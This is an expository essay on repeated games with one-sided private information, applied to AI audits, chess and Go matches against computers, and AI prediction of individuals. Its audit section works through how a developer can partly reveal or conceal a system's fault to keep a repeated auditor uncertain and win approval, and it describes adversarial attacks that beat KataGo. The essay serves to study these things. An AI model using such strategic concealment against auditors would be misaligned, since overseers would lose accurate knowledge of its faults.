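| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 plays Top in game a and Bottom in game b, player 1 gets 2 on average in the first round, whichever column player 2 picks. But player 2 then knows which game it is and plays Middle in a or Left in b, so player 1 gets 0 in every later round and the long-run average is 0.

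Hiding the information completely is no better. If player 1's choice of row does not depend on the game, player 2 still considers both games equally likely, so the expected payoffs are the averages of the two tables, which are 2, 2 and 0 in both rows. Player 2 plays Right every time, and player 1 again averages 0.

Player 1 can do better by giving away part of the secret. In game a, player 1 picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. In game b, these probabilities are reversed. Player 1 chooses once and keeps the same row for the rest of the match. If player 2 sees Top, player 2's estimate of the probability of game a rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and if player 2 sees Bottom, it falls to 1/4. Player 2 learns nothing from further rounds, since the row never changes.

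At a belief of 3/4, the average payoffs from Top are 3, 1 and 1, so player 1 gets at least 1 whatever player 2 does. By symmetry, Bottom also gives at least 1 at a belief of 1/4. Partial disclosure therefore guarantees 1 a round, while full use of the knowledge and full secrecy each guarantee 0.

### How much to give away

Player 1 has a great deal of freedom in steering player 2's beliefs. By the splitting lemma of Aumann and Maschler, player 1 can produce any set of later beliefs whose probability-weighted average equals the starting belief. To produce belief pₛ with overall probability λₛ, player 1 sends signal s (a choice of row, for example) in game k with probability

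λₛ · pₛ(k) / p(k)

where p(k) is the starting probability of game k and pₛ(k) is its probability after the signal. In the third example, λₛ is 1/2, pₛ(a) is 3/4 and p(a) is 1/2, which gives the 3/4 chance of playing Top in game a.

To find the best split, let u(p) be the value of a single round when neither player knows the game and game a has probability p. In the third example, u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4 − 4p and |4p − 2|. Its graph is shaped like an M, with peaks of 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 and zeros at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the other side's belief starts at 1/2, the informed player does best by moving it to one of the peaks.

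The general rule is to stretch a string over the graph of u and read off its height at the starting belief. Mathematicians call the resulting curve the concavification of u, or cav u. It is the lowest curve that never passes below u and never bends upwards:

cav u(p) = max { Σₛ λₛ u(pₛ) : Σₛ λₛ pₛ = p }

Aumann and Maschler proved that cav u(p) is the value of the endlessly repeated game. Player 1 can guarantee it, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more. For a game of n rounds with value vₙ(p) per round, Renault gives the bounds

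cav u(p) ≤ vₙ(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M · Σₖ √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √n

where M is the largest payoff in the tables, ignoring signs. In the third example M is 4 and the sum is 1, so the value lies between 1 and 1 + 4/√n. After 1,600 rounds, the length of the match can add at most 0.1 to player 1's average.

The square root comes from a limit on how much beliefs can move. If player 2 reasons correctly, their current belief is the best forecast of their next one. The expected squares of all the shifts in the probability of a game therefore add up to at most p(1 − p), however long the match. Over n rounds, the average size of a shift is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). To earn more than u in some round, player 1 must choose a move that depends on the game, and such a move shifts player 2's belief. Player 1 can do this only so often before player 2 learns which game they are playing. Renault also shows that the informed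 player's average advantage never grows as the number of rounds increases.

In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) had people play simple games of this type in a laboratory. The information never hurt its holder, and it was worth less in longer games. Its measured value matched the theory in most cases. But when the best strategy was to ignore what they knew, subjects could not do so completely.

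### How the uninformed side can protect itself

Without a model of player 1's strategy, player 2 can't tell how far a move of Top should shift a belief, but Renault describes a method that doesn't require such a model. Player 2 sets a ceiling for each game and tracks what player 1 would have earned so far if that game were the real one. In the third example, both ceilings are 1.

*Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion* (Tomala, 2021) gives a rule for choosing each of player 2's moves. Player 2 works out how far each running average is above its ceiling, turns the excesses into weights that add up to 1, and plays as if these weights were the probabilities of the games. Suppose player 1 always plays Top and player 2 starts with Left. Player 1 has earned 4 if the game is a and 0 if it is b. Only the first figure is above its ceiling, so player 2 plays the best reply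 to game a, which is Middle. Both averages are now 2, the weights are equal, and player 2 plays Right. From then on, the rule has player 2 alternate between Middle and Right. After 100 rounds, player 1's average is 1.02 whichever game is real.

The method also partly protects player 2 against a wrong estimate of the odds. Ceilings of 1 and 1 are the best choice for any starting probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and they limit player 1's long-run average to about 1 even if the true probability is outside that range. But if game a has a probability of only 10%, player 2 could have held player 1 to an average of 0.4 by setting ceilings of 4 for game a and 0 for game b. Those ceilings are dangerous if the 10% is wrong, because they let player 1 earn up to 4 a round whenever the game is a.

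### A developer facing a repeat auditor

The third example can serve as a simple model of auditing. The developer knows whether its system has fault a or fault b, and the same auditor checks it repeatedly. Middle is a check for fault a, and Left is a check for fault b. The developer gains nothing if the auditor chooses the check that matches the fault, and 4 if the auditor chooses the other one. Right is a general check, which catches the developer only if its preparations do not suit the system's actual fault. If the developer always prepares for the actual fault, the auditor soon learns which fault to check for. By sometimes preparing for the other fault, the developer can keep the auditor from becoming more than 75% sure.

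In this model, repetition halves the value of the developer's knowledge, from 2 in a single audit to 1 per audit in the long run. The formula's upper limit on that value only becomes informative after 16 audits. For ten audits, the limit is 2.26, which is above the 2 that the developer could gain from one audit. Few developers will face more than 16 full audits by one auditor, but a single audit may contain thousands of test prompts, and each could count as a separate audit in the model if the auditor adapts as it goes.

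Kovařík and colleagues see much room for game theory in AI evaluation but warn that an abstract model may omit important aspects of reality and mislead practitioners who take it at face value. They suggest using such models to examine specific arguments that a system is safe. The first assumption to examine here is that the audit is zero-sum. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether an operator has really removed people's data from a trained model, and its game is not zero-sum. The operator weighs the model's performance against the risk of a fine and of having to remove the data properly, while the auditor weighs the results of enforcement against its cost.

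When their interests differ only in part, the developer may also just tell the auditor something, and how much the auditor can believe depends on the payoffs. Tomala gives an example that fits an auditor deciding whether to approve a system that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The developer gets 1 from approval and 0 from refusal, whether the system is sound or faulty. The auditor gets 5 for approving a sound system, −10 for approving a faulty one and 1 for refusing. The developer always wants approval, so it would give the same assurance about either system. The auditor therefore learns nothing from the assurance and refuses, since approving would give it −2.5 on average, compared with 1 for refusing. If both sides wanted a sound system approved and a faulty one refused, the developer could tell the truth and the auditor could believe it.

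The developer could do better by committing in advance to a test and to publishing the result. With these payoffs, its best test passes every sound system and 4 out of 11 faulty ones. A pass makes the auditor about 73% sure the system is sound, which is just enough for approval, and the developer wins approval 68% of the time. The auditor's expected payoff is still 1, the same as for refusing every system. This is concavification again, applied to the developer's chance of approval.

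Recent models of AI audits do not combine a lasting secret with repeated play, as Aumann and Maschler did. *Governing AI Forgetting* assumes that the auditor knows the relevant facts about the model, for instance from registries under the EU's AI Act, and is uncertain only about what the operator will do. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) describes a single audit whose design the developer can see in advance. Its guarantees fail if the developer can tamper with how results are released, and it lists repeated audits and concealment among the problems that need different models.

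AI systems also change between audits. Aumann and Maschler's game is the special case in which the state never changes, as *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) notes. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies a game that switches at random between two states, where only one player sees the switches. The other player's belief drifts back towards the long-run odds as old observations become less relevant. The informed player's best strategy alternates between periods of hiding and revealing information.

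Suppose each new release has a 5% chance of swapping fault a for fault b or the reverse. An auditor who was 75% sure of fault a is only 72.5% sure after one release. In the third example, the developer earns less as the belief moves towards 1/2, so it has to reveal a little more information, which can return the belief to 75% with probability 0.95 and move it to 25% with probability 0.05. The developer still averages 1 a round, but it reveals information at every release instead of once. The auditor needs fresh transcripts to remain 75% sure.

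The model also scores both sides by their average result, but the outcome of a series of audits may depend on something else, such as whether failures pass a threshold. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, consider payoffs that depend in any way on long-run behaviour. The informed player can still guarantee cav u, and needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But unless the uninformed player knows the informed player's strategy, it may no longer be able to hold the informed player to that amount.

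### When the developer does not know what the auditor believes

In Aumann and Maschler's model, the developer knows both the fault and the auditor's starting belief. A real developer may not know what the auditor has read, whom it has interviewed or how it has interpreted earlier tests. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) analyses this situation. A random draw first selects one of two beliefs, and only player 2 (the auditor) learns which. A second draw then selects the game, with the probability given by that belief, and only player 1 (the developer) learns the result.

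In the third example, a developer that doesn't know the auditor's starting belief cannot choose the right amount to reveal. The developer plays Top with probability 3/4 under fault a and 1/4 under fault b, so Top is three times as likely under a. An auditor who initially gives fault a probability 1/2 moves to 3/4 after seeing Top, as the developer intends. But an auditor who starts at 1/4 moves only to 1/2, the bottom of the dip, where the general check holds the developer to 0. Against that auditor, the developer should have always played Bottom, revealing nothing and guaranteeing itself 1.

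Sorin and Zamir prove that the endlessly repeated game then need not have a value, because the most the informed player can guarantee itself can be less than the lowest payoff to which the uninformed player can be sure of holding it. In their example, the informed player can guarantee itself only 0, but the uninformed player cannot be sure of holding it to 0. The lowest limit the uninformed player can enforce is what the informed player would earn if it also knew the uninformed player's belief.

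An auditor has some reason to keep its earlier findings private, since a developer that knew them could work out how much to reveal. Sorin and Zamir conclude that the results for one-sided information apply only if the informed player knows the other side's beliefs as well as the true payoffs. A developer with complete records of its own system may still not know what the auditor believes.

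## What happened in matches when one side could not study the other?

In theory, having a record of the opponent's earlier play can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game such as chess. Matches between champions and computer programs give some idea of how much it helps in practice, because the human players could see very different amounts of the programs' earlier play. But nobody designed these matches as experiments, and the programs, the hardware and the players' condition also changed from one match to the next.

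### Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, had almost nothing to study before he played IBM's Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. The full version of the machine played only six games under tournament conditions, all in that match, according to *Deep Blue* (2001) by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, three of the machine's builders. Its chips had arrived three weeks before the match, as Murray Campbell recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006).

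Kasparov lost the first game to Deep Blue, then studied the program's play, found weaknesses, and won three of the other five games and drew two (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). The final score was 4–2, and most observers thought his advantage would have kept growing in a longer match. Tiredness cannot explain this pattern, because Kasparov said "I'm exhausted" after the fourth game, when the score was 2–2, and then won the last two (Maclean's, 1996).

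Kasparov may have learned how to beat Deep Blue, but its builders had not finished debugging it, and its faults may explain part of his success. According to Harding's *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* (2003), Deep Blue's opening book (its store of prepared first moves) failed to load properly in the second game, and a mistake at move 18 exposed a software bug. Campbell also remembers programming errors that crashed the system during the match.

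### The rebuilt machine of 1997

Before the rematch in New York in May 1997, IBM's team could study all of Kasparov's published games, including the six he had played against its machine in 1996. The team redesigned the evaluation function, which scores positions, and increased the number of features the system could recognise from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Campbell and colleagues write that some of the new features were added to address specific problems in the 1996 games, and others to address problems in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480.

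Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared Deep Blue's opening book of about 4,000 positions and worked hardest on the openings they expected from Kasparov. When the book ran out, Deep Blue could use a population record of 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently and with good results.

Kasparov had only six games to study, all played by an earlier version of Deep Blue. The team prepared the new version in secret, and Schaeffer and Plaat write that outsiders knew only that it had a new chip and that Benjamin was working on it full-time. However, a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, played exhibition games around the country. According to IBM's history page, *Deep Blue*, the team also developed ways to disguise the computer's strategy.

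The match rules, which Yergin (2005) copied to a chess forum in *A Blast from the past*, also let IBM replace any of the machine's hardware or software whenever it was not Kasparov's turn to move. Kasparov wrote in his Time essay, *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, that IBM claimed it could change the program's style in mid-match and its evaluation from game to game.

Kasparov had no useful record of this opponent, so he relied on what he knew of computers in general. The usual advice was to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for the machine to make strategic mistakes. According to Sadler's *Deep Blue rediscovered* (2024), Kasparov planned to use the first few games to learn how the new machine played. The plan worked in the first game, which he won.

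Kasparov's approach failed in the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and played a quiet bishop move that Kasparov thought only the best human players could find. He suggested that a person might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler explanation. As the machine searched deeper, its first choice began to look worse, so it spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three and found a better one. Kasparov had assumed that Deep Blue would not play much better than commercial programs. In Albrecht and Stone's terms, Deep Blue's true type was not among those he had considered.

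He also resigned that game in a position he could have drawn. Kasparov explained that he had trusted the machine not to overlook the draw, but Deep Blue had missed it. This time he had overestimated his opponent rather than underestimated it. The next three games were draws, although Kasparov had the better position at some point in each. Deep Blue won the sixth game in 19 moves and the match by 3½–2½.

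### Did IBM's knowledge of Kasparov decide the match?

Campbell and colleagues report that none of the openings IBM's team had prepared especially for Kasparov arose in the match, because he avoided his normal repertoire. Before the second game, he chose a variation he expected the computer's database to lack, according to an adviser's account in Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich's *A new era*. Campbell later said he would have advised Kasparov to do much the same, since the team was bound to have prepared for his usual openings.

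Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov lost both games in openings he rarely played as Black, and they count poor choices of opening among the main reasons for his defeat. IBM's preparation may therefore have hurt him without being used, by leading him to avoid his usual openings. He also changed openings because he wanted quiet positions in which the machine's calculation would matter less.

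Accounts disagree about why Kasparov, in the sixth game, allowed a knight sacrifice that was already known to be very strong. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) reports that his adviser Michael Khodarkovsky called the choice a gamble that the computer would not give up material. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* also says that he assumed the line was not in Deep Blue's opening book. But Chabris's *Brave New Chess World* reports that Kasparov's spokesman confirmed that Kasparov had mistakenly played one move when he had prepared another.

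If Kasparov's move was a gamble, it failed because of a change he could not have known about. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on IBM's team, told New in Chess in 2009 that they had added the sacrifice to the program's opening book that same morning. Even a copy of the program from the previous day would have misled Kasparov. If the move was a slip, access to records played no part in the decisive game.

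### The dispute over the logs

During the match, Kasparov asked for printouts showing how Deep Blue had chosen its moves. After the fifth game he demanded that the arbiter seal the logs so that he could examine them later. IBM denied any wrongdoing, and the team's leader, C. J. Tan, said the company would publish the logs. According to Chabris, Kasparov received the log of the second game after the match, and his spokesman said it lacked the information Kasparov's side needed. The official appeals committee and almost all independent observers concluded that nobody had cheated. IBM later published the logs on its website. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that by 2005 ordinary chess programs could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had made.

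The logs could help settle the accusation after the match, but by then Kasparov could no longer use them to prepare. They might have been useful after the first game. Campbell told Nate Silver, for the 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, that a bug had caused Deep Blue to make an essentially random move near the end of that game. A log would have shown Kasparov's side the fault, but without one they took the move, by Silver's account, as a sign that the machine could see extraordinarily far ahead.

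IBM had a reasonable case for keeping its work private. Players do not normally show opponents their preparation, and Kasparov wrote that he had accepted the conditions. Schaeffer and Plaat agree that IBM's position as both his opponent and the sponsor paying the officials was a legitimate concern, but they add that this had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

Kasparov then challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days, with an independent organiser. He wanted to see in advance the logs of ten games between Deep Blue and a neutral opponent, played with his representative present. IBM declined and retired the machine. "We've climbed Mount Everest," a spokesperson said (Keene, 1997, *Blue funk*). Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the chip, left IBM and bought the rights to it to arrange a match himself. Kasparov's agent eventually replied that Kasparov did not want to be involved, and Hsu gave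 up (Quah, 2000, *Awaiting foreign flavours*).

The two matches cannot show how much Kasparov's lack of access hurt him, because the biggest difference between them was the machine. He had little to study before either match. He won the first by learning during play and lost the second to a machine that was faster and better tested, and that could be changed between games.

### A frozen copy for Kramnik

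Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, got much better terms than Kasparov had for his match against the program Deep Fritz. Its developer, the German company ChessBase, had to freeze the code several months before the match and give him that exact version. The Chessprogramming wiki connects this concession with Kasparov's experience of playing an almost unknown opponent.

*BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions* (Laight, 2001) reposts the organisers' September 2001 answers setting out the conditions. Kramnik's assistant, Miguel Illescas, who had also helped IBM, had already received an early copy of the program. Between games, ChessBase could add at most ten ply (single moves by one player) to the opening book and change how strongly the program preferred lines already in it. To detect other changes, the arbiter could run the program on test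 positions and compare its answers with those from before the match.

Some critics thought that having a copy of Fritz gave Kramnik too much of an advantage. They argued that he could use it to find games in which Fritz lost and then repeat them move for move. The organisers replied that this might work once, but the Fritz team could then steer the program into a different line. They also dismissed the worry that the match computer, with eight processors, would be faster than Kramnik's own, because a slower computer should find the same moves if given more time per move.

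The match took place in Bahrain in October 2002, about a year later than planned. Kramnik won the second and third games and led 3–1 at the halfway point. According to Harding, Kramnik exchanged queens before move 10 in each of the first three games, which led to simplified positions that the program handled badly. This looks like good preparation, though exchanging queens was also a well-known way to play against computers.

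According to ChessBase, the Fritz team used the two rest days to work on the weaknesses that Kramnik had exposed. It chose openings that kept the queens on the board, and the program won the fifth and sixth games. The last two were short draws, for a final score of 4–4. Although the team could change only the opening book, it could still adapt, because a different opening was enough to keep Fritz away from the positions it played worst.

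Kramnik's own mistakes also contributed. In the fifth game he gave away a piece in what he called a "blackout", and in the sixth he resigned a position he could have held. Harding thought he looked tired before the last game, and a copy of the program could not have prevented that.

Kasparov drew both of his computer matches in 2003, against Deep Junior and X3D Fritz, a version of Fritz. Both opponents resembled programs sold in shops, though with extra features and special preparation, so he had similar programs to study. Harding considered one win over X3D Fritz the best game Kasparov ever played against a computer.

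### The rules of 2006

When Kramnik played a newer Deep Fritz in Bonn in November 2006, the rules gave him most of what Kasparov had asked for in 1997. The table compares the two matches, using ChessPro's *Match Rules* for the 2006 match.

| | Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| What the player could study beforehand | Six games by an earlier version | The final program, almost eight weeks before the match |
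| Changes to the program | Allowed at any time except on Kasparov's turn | Bug fixes only, reported in writing and demonstrated on a test position |
| Changes to the opening book | No stated limit | Ten ply in the line just played, plus changed preferences |
| View of the opening book during play | None | Live display until the program began to calculate |
| The computer's analysis | Game 2 log after the match, the others later | Printout after every game |
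| Result for the human player | Lost 2½–3½ | Lost 2–4 |

The display gave Kramnik an unusual advantage. While a position was still in the opening book, he could see every book move, how each had scored in grandmaster games and how much weight Fritz gave it. When Fritz began calculating its own moves, the operator told the arbiter, who checked the machine and turned off Kramnik's screen.

The arbiter could check whether the Fritz team had kept to the freeze. The team gave its changes to the opening book to the arbiter in confidence, and only the arbiter could enter them. After each game, the arbiter tried to reproduce the opening on a separate computer, using the version Kramnik had received. The Fritz team had to explain any discrepancy and could lose the game for a violation. Kramnik's team could also copy the program directly from the match computer at any stage, under the arbiter's supervision.

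The rules still left some room for judgement, because they banned new positional knowledge but allowed ChessBase to correct "obvious positional errors", and the line between the two is not clear. ChessBase also did not have to tell Kramnik the size of the program's hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already examined. That setting makes the choice of move slightly unpredictable, so the arbiter needed to know it to repeat the program's calculations.

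FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records that Kramnik lost 4–2, with four draws and no wins. In the second game he overlooked a checkmate in one move. He had better access to the program than any champion before him but did worse than in 2002, most likely because the program had become stronger, and predicting an opponent's move is of limited use if the move is good.

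### How much a short match can show

Kasparov and Kramnik played 26 games against these two machines over four matches and drew 13 of them. If a player and a computer were equally strong, drew half their games and won a quarter each, the player's score over six games would have a standard deviation of √(6 × 0.125), or about 0.87 points. Kasparov scored 4 points in 1996 and 2½ in 1997. Under these assumptions, a fall of at least 1½ points between two matches would happen by chance about 15% of the time, even if neither side had changed.

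Kramnik's 2006 result is also inconclusive on its own, because an equally strong player would score 2 points or fewer in about 19% of six-game matches. One match is too short to reveal a modest benefit from studying the opponent, and comparisons between matches are confounded by changes in hardware and software. The results are more informative about large effects, since Kramnik had no reliable way to win even with a copy of the program, and Kasparov still had chances without one.

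### AlphaGo's old games

The imbalance was different when Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, faced DeepMind's AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind had published five formal games from the previous October, in which AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. Lee judged from them that he would win easily, but he lost 4–1.

Those games came from a much weaker version. DeepMind's later ratings put the program that played Fan at 3,144 points and the one that played Lee at 3,739. Under the standard rating formula, that 595-point gap means the newer version would score about 97% against the older one. The ratings rest partly on games between programs and may exaggerate the difference against people, but Lee's information was clearly out of date. As in one of Li and Huang's poker tests, the old record did not show a recent change.

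AlphaGo gained its advantage without studying Lee specifically. According to DeepMind's 2016 paper in Nature, the program first learned from about 30 million positions in games by strong amateurs on an internet server, and then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the team had not trained it on Lee's games in particular. One professional plays far too few games in a career for that kind of training.

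AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, did not need records of human games at all. It learned only from games against itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

Lee's only win came in the fourth game, after he had seen three games by the version he was facing. He played a move that AlphaGo had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and the program responded badly. Later players had better access to the program's games but did not repeat his success. Around the end of 2016, an improved version won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, and anyone could study those games. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

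### OpenAI Five and repeated play

Members of the public could try their own tests on OpenAI Five as well as study its old games. The system controlled a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2 and had learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. It beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for four days.

Over four days of open play, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games of Dota 2 against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them. Only 29 teams beat it, for a total of 42 games, so some teams won more than once. They may have found a weakness, or they may simply have been very good. No method emerged that most teams could use to beat it. But the test was short, and Dota 2 takes great skill, so a team might recognise a weakness and still lack the coordination to exploit it.

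An earlier OpenAI program fared worse. In August 2017 it beat leading professionals at a simplified version of the game with one player on each side. OpenAI then let other people play it, and they soon found successful tricks. One was to lure away the computer-controlled soldiers that normally march towards the enemy, which disrupted the program's play. OpenAI said it could fix such problems by training the program further on those situations.

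### A weakness in KataGo that people had missed

The strongest evidence that access to a stronger opponent can let a weaker player beat it comes from KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. From 2019, players could download it, examine its code and play it as often as they liked, but only a computer search found the weakness that made it easy to beat.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. When the second program looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore predict them almost perfectly, and KataGo could not adapt because it did not learn from its defeats. The second program won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo had enough time per move to play at a superhuman level.

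The attacking program won without playing Go well. It let KataGo surround a group of its stones with a ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo was highly exploitable although it beat every ordinary opponent. Kramnik had also received a copy of his opponent, Deep Fritz, but he and his assistants looked for weaknesses mostly by playing and analysing, while the researchers could search over a vast number of games. KataGo's weakness also happened to be one that a person could learn to use. Deep Fritz may have had no such weakness, or Kramnik may have lacked the tools to find it.

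The researchers' attacking program also won a few per cent of its games against two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. This is far below 97%, but it shows that studying a copy of one system can reveal something about a rival system that nobody has studied.

Repairing KataGo proved difficult. Its developers added examples of the attack to its training, which helped against the original method. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against three kinds of defence. The attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on examples of the attack, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a new program built on a different type of network. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. The repairs protected KataGo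 mainly against attacks it had trained on, and anyone with a copy of the new version could search for other attacks that worked.

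## What can an AI do with one person's record?

The researchers who beat KataGo had a copy of it and could play against it as often as they liked. Nobody can copy a person, so an AI system that faces one has to work from a record of that person's past behaviour, such as a few dozen games or a purchase history. Its operator can supplement this with a population record. The individual record is useful only if it improves the system's predictions and the system or its operator can use them to get a better result.

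### Twenty games by one chess player

Chess gives a clear measure of prediction, because each predicted move either matches the player's move or doesn't. Maia, a program that learned from games on the chess site Lichess, predicts the moves people make rather than the best moves. Adapting it to one player used to take about 5,000 games, or roughly 1,000 hours of play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, Maia4All, that needs only about 20 games.

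Maia4All builds on Maia-2, a population model that sorts players into 11 skill levels and represents each level by an embedding, a list of numbers that adjusts its predictions. Tang and colleagues picked the most active players at every level as prototypes, gave each one a separate embedding and retrained the model on their games. When a new player arrives, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves most resemble the new player's. The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of those prototypes' embeddings, and the system then refines it on the player's own moves. This resembles Albrecht and Stone's type-based reasoning, with prototypes in place of types.

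From 800 positions, or about 20 games, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of a new player's moves. Maia-2, which was given only the player's skill level, predicted 51.5%, so the record helped with about one extra move in 60. Most of the gain depended on the prototypes, since tuning Maia-2 directly on the same 800 positions reached only 51.9%. With 500 games, Maia4All still reached only 53.7%. No method could come close to 100%, because people don't always make the same move in the same position.

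The same 20 games are much more useful for identifying a player than for predicting their moves. The matching network picked the right person out of 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time. A regular player who opens a new account may therefore be easy to recognise, even though most of their moves remain about as hard to predict as anyone else's.

Champions are no easier to predict. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century by a simpler method. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%, and for Kasparov from 45.2% to 45.3%. But when they compared the overall pattern of moves, each player's unseen games resembled that player's other games more than anyone else's. A champion's style is recognisable over many games but does little to help predict the next move. These figures may understate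 how useful a record is to an opponent preparing for a match, because preparation concentrates on openings, and Tang and colleagues excluded the first ten single moves of every game from their test.

### Predicting choices outside chess

Binz, Akata and colleagues applied the same idea to psychological experiments in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. Participants had, for example, chosen between slot machines or lotteries, or memorised sequences of letters.

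Given the instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice. Binz and colleagues tested it on people whose data they had kept out of training. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

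In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of the responses of an artificial agent with matched statistics. The original human participants had also predicted human responses better than the agent's.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that predicting a person's next choice is also easier than simulating the person. In one task, the first of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice and switch after a few rounds. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in nearly every round, but it never switches when it plays by itself. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted to the swap less reliably than the original Llama, and in some runs did not adapt at all. A company might use such a model to estimate whether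 a customer will accept the offer in front of her, but rehearsing a whole negotiation against it would be risky.

Centaur also never learned how one person's behaviour carries over from task to task, because its data did not follow people between experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data from 591 people who each completed tasks in two of four categories. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's behaviour in another. One category covered choices between risky or delayed rewards. When the model had seen a person only in a different category, it gave the person's actual choice in this category a typical probability of 49%, against 45% for Centaur and 48% for an ordinary Qwen language model. This advantage is small, but further tests showed that the model's gains depended on seeing the right person's behaviour.

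Much richer records have also added little. A digital twin is a language model given a person's data and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then asked the twins and the people new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and its counterpart's, with the gap expressed as a share of the answer scale.

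| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

On the first measure, the 500 answers did no better than facts such as age, income and political party. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that low average error can hide this problem, because a model that gives everyone a typical answer is rarely far off. The correlations are more informative about individuals, and the full file did raise them. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

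A seller usually wants to predict whether a person who bought a product at one price will pay that price again. This is narrower than what these studies predicted, and a purchase history is direct evidence about it.

### What a purchase history is worth to a seller

Suppose a seller offers the same good to the same buyers in two periods. Half the buyers value it at 10 each time and half at 4. The good costs nothing to make, and neither side discounts the future. All revenue figures below are averages per buyer.

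Without records, the seller faces the same choice in each period. A price of 10 sells to half the buyers and brings in 5, while a price of 4 sells to everyone and brings in 4. The seller charges 10 in both periods and earns 10 in total.

Now suppose the seller keeps records and the buyers don't suspect it. The seller again charges 10 at first and earns 5, but it now knows who bought. In the second period it charges those buyers 10, which brings in another 5, and everyone else 4, which brings in 2. It earns 12 in total.

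If buyers know about the records, this plan fails. If a high-value buyer pays 10 in the first period, the seller will charge her 10 again in the second, and she gains nothing from either purchase. If she doesn't buy in the first period, the seller takes her for a low-value buyer and charges her 4 in the second, so she gains 6. She will therefore buy at a first-period price of p only if 10 − p is at least 6, so p can be at most 4. But at a price of 4 everyone buys, and the record no longer shows which buyers are high-value. The seller earns 4 in the first period and 5 in the second by charging everyone 10, for a total of 9.

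The seller earns less if it charges 10 at the start. If more than a third of the high-value buyers bought at that price, high-value buyers would be so rare among those left that the seller would cut its second price to 4, and the early buyers would have done better to wait. If exactly a third buy, the seller earns about 6.7.

| | First price | Second price | Seller's revenue | Gain to each high-value buyer |
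|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Records, unsuspecting buyers | 10 | 10 or 4, depending on the record | 12 | 0 |
| Records, buyers who know | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

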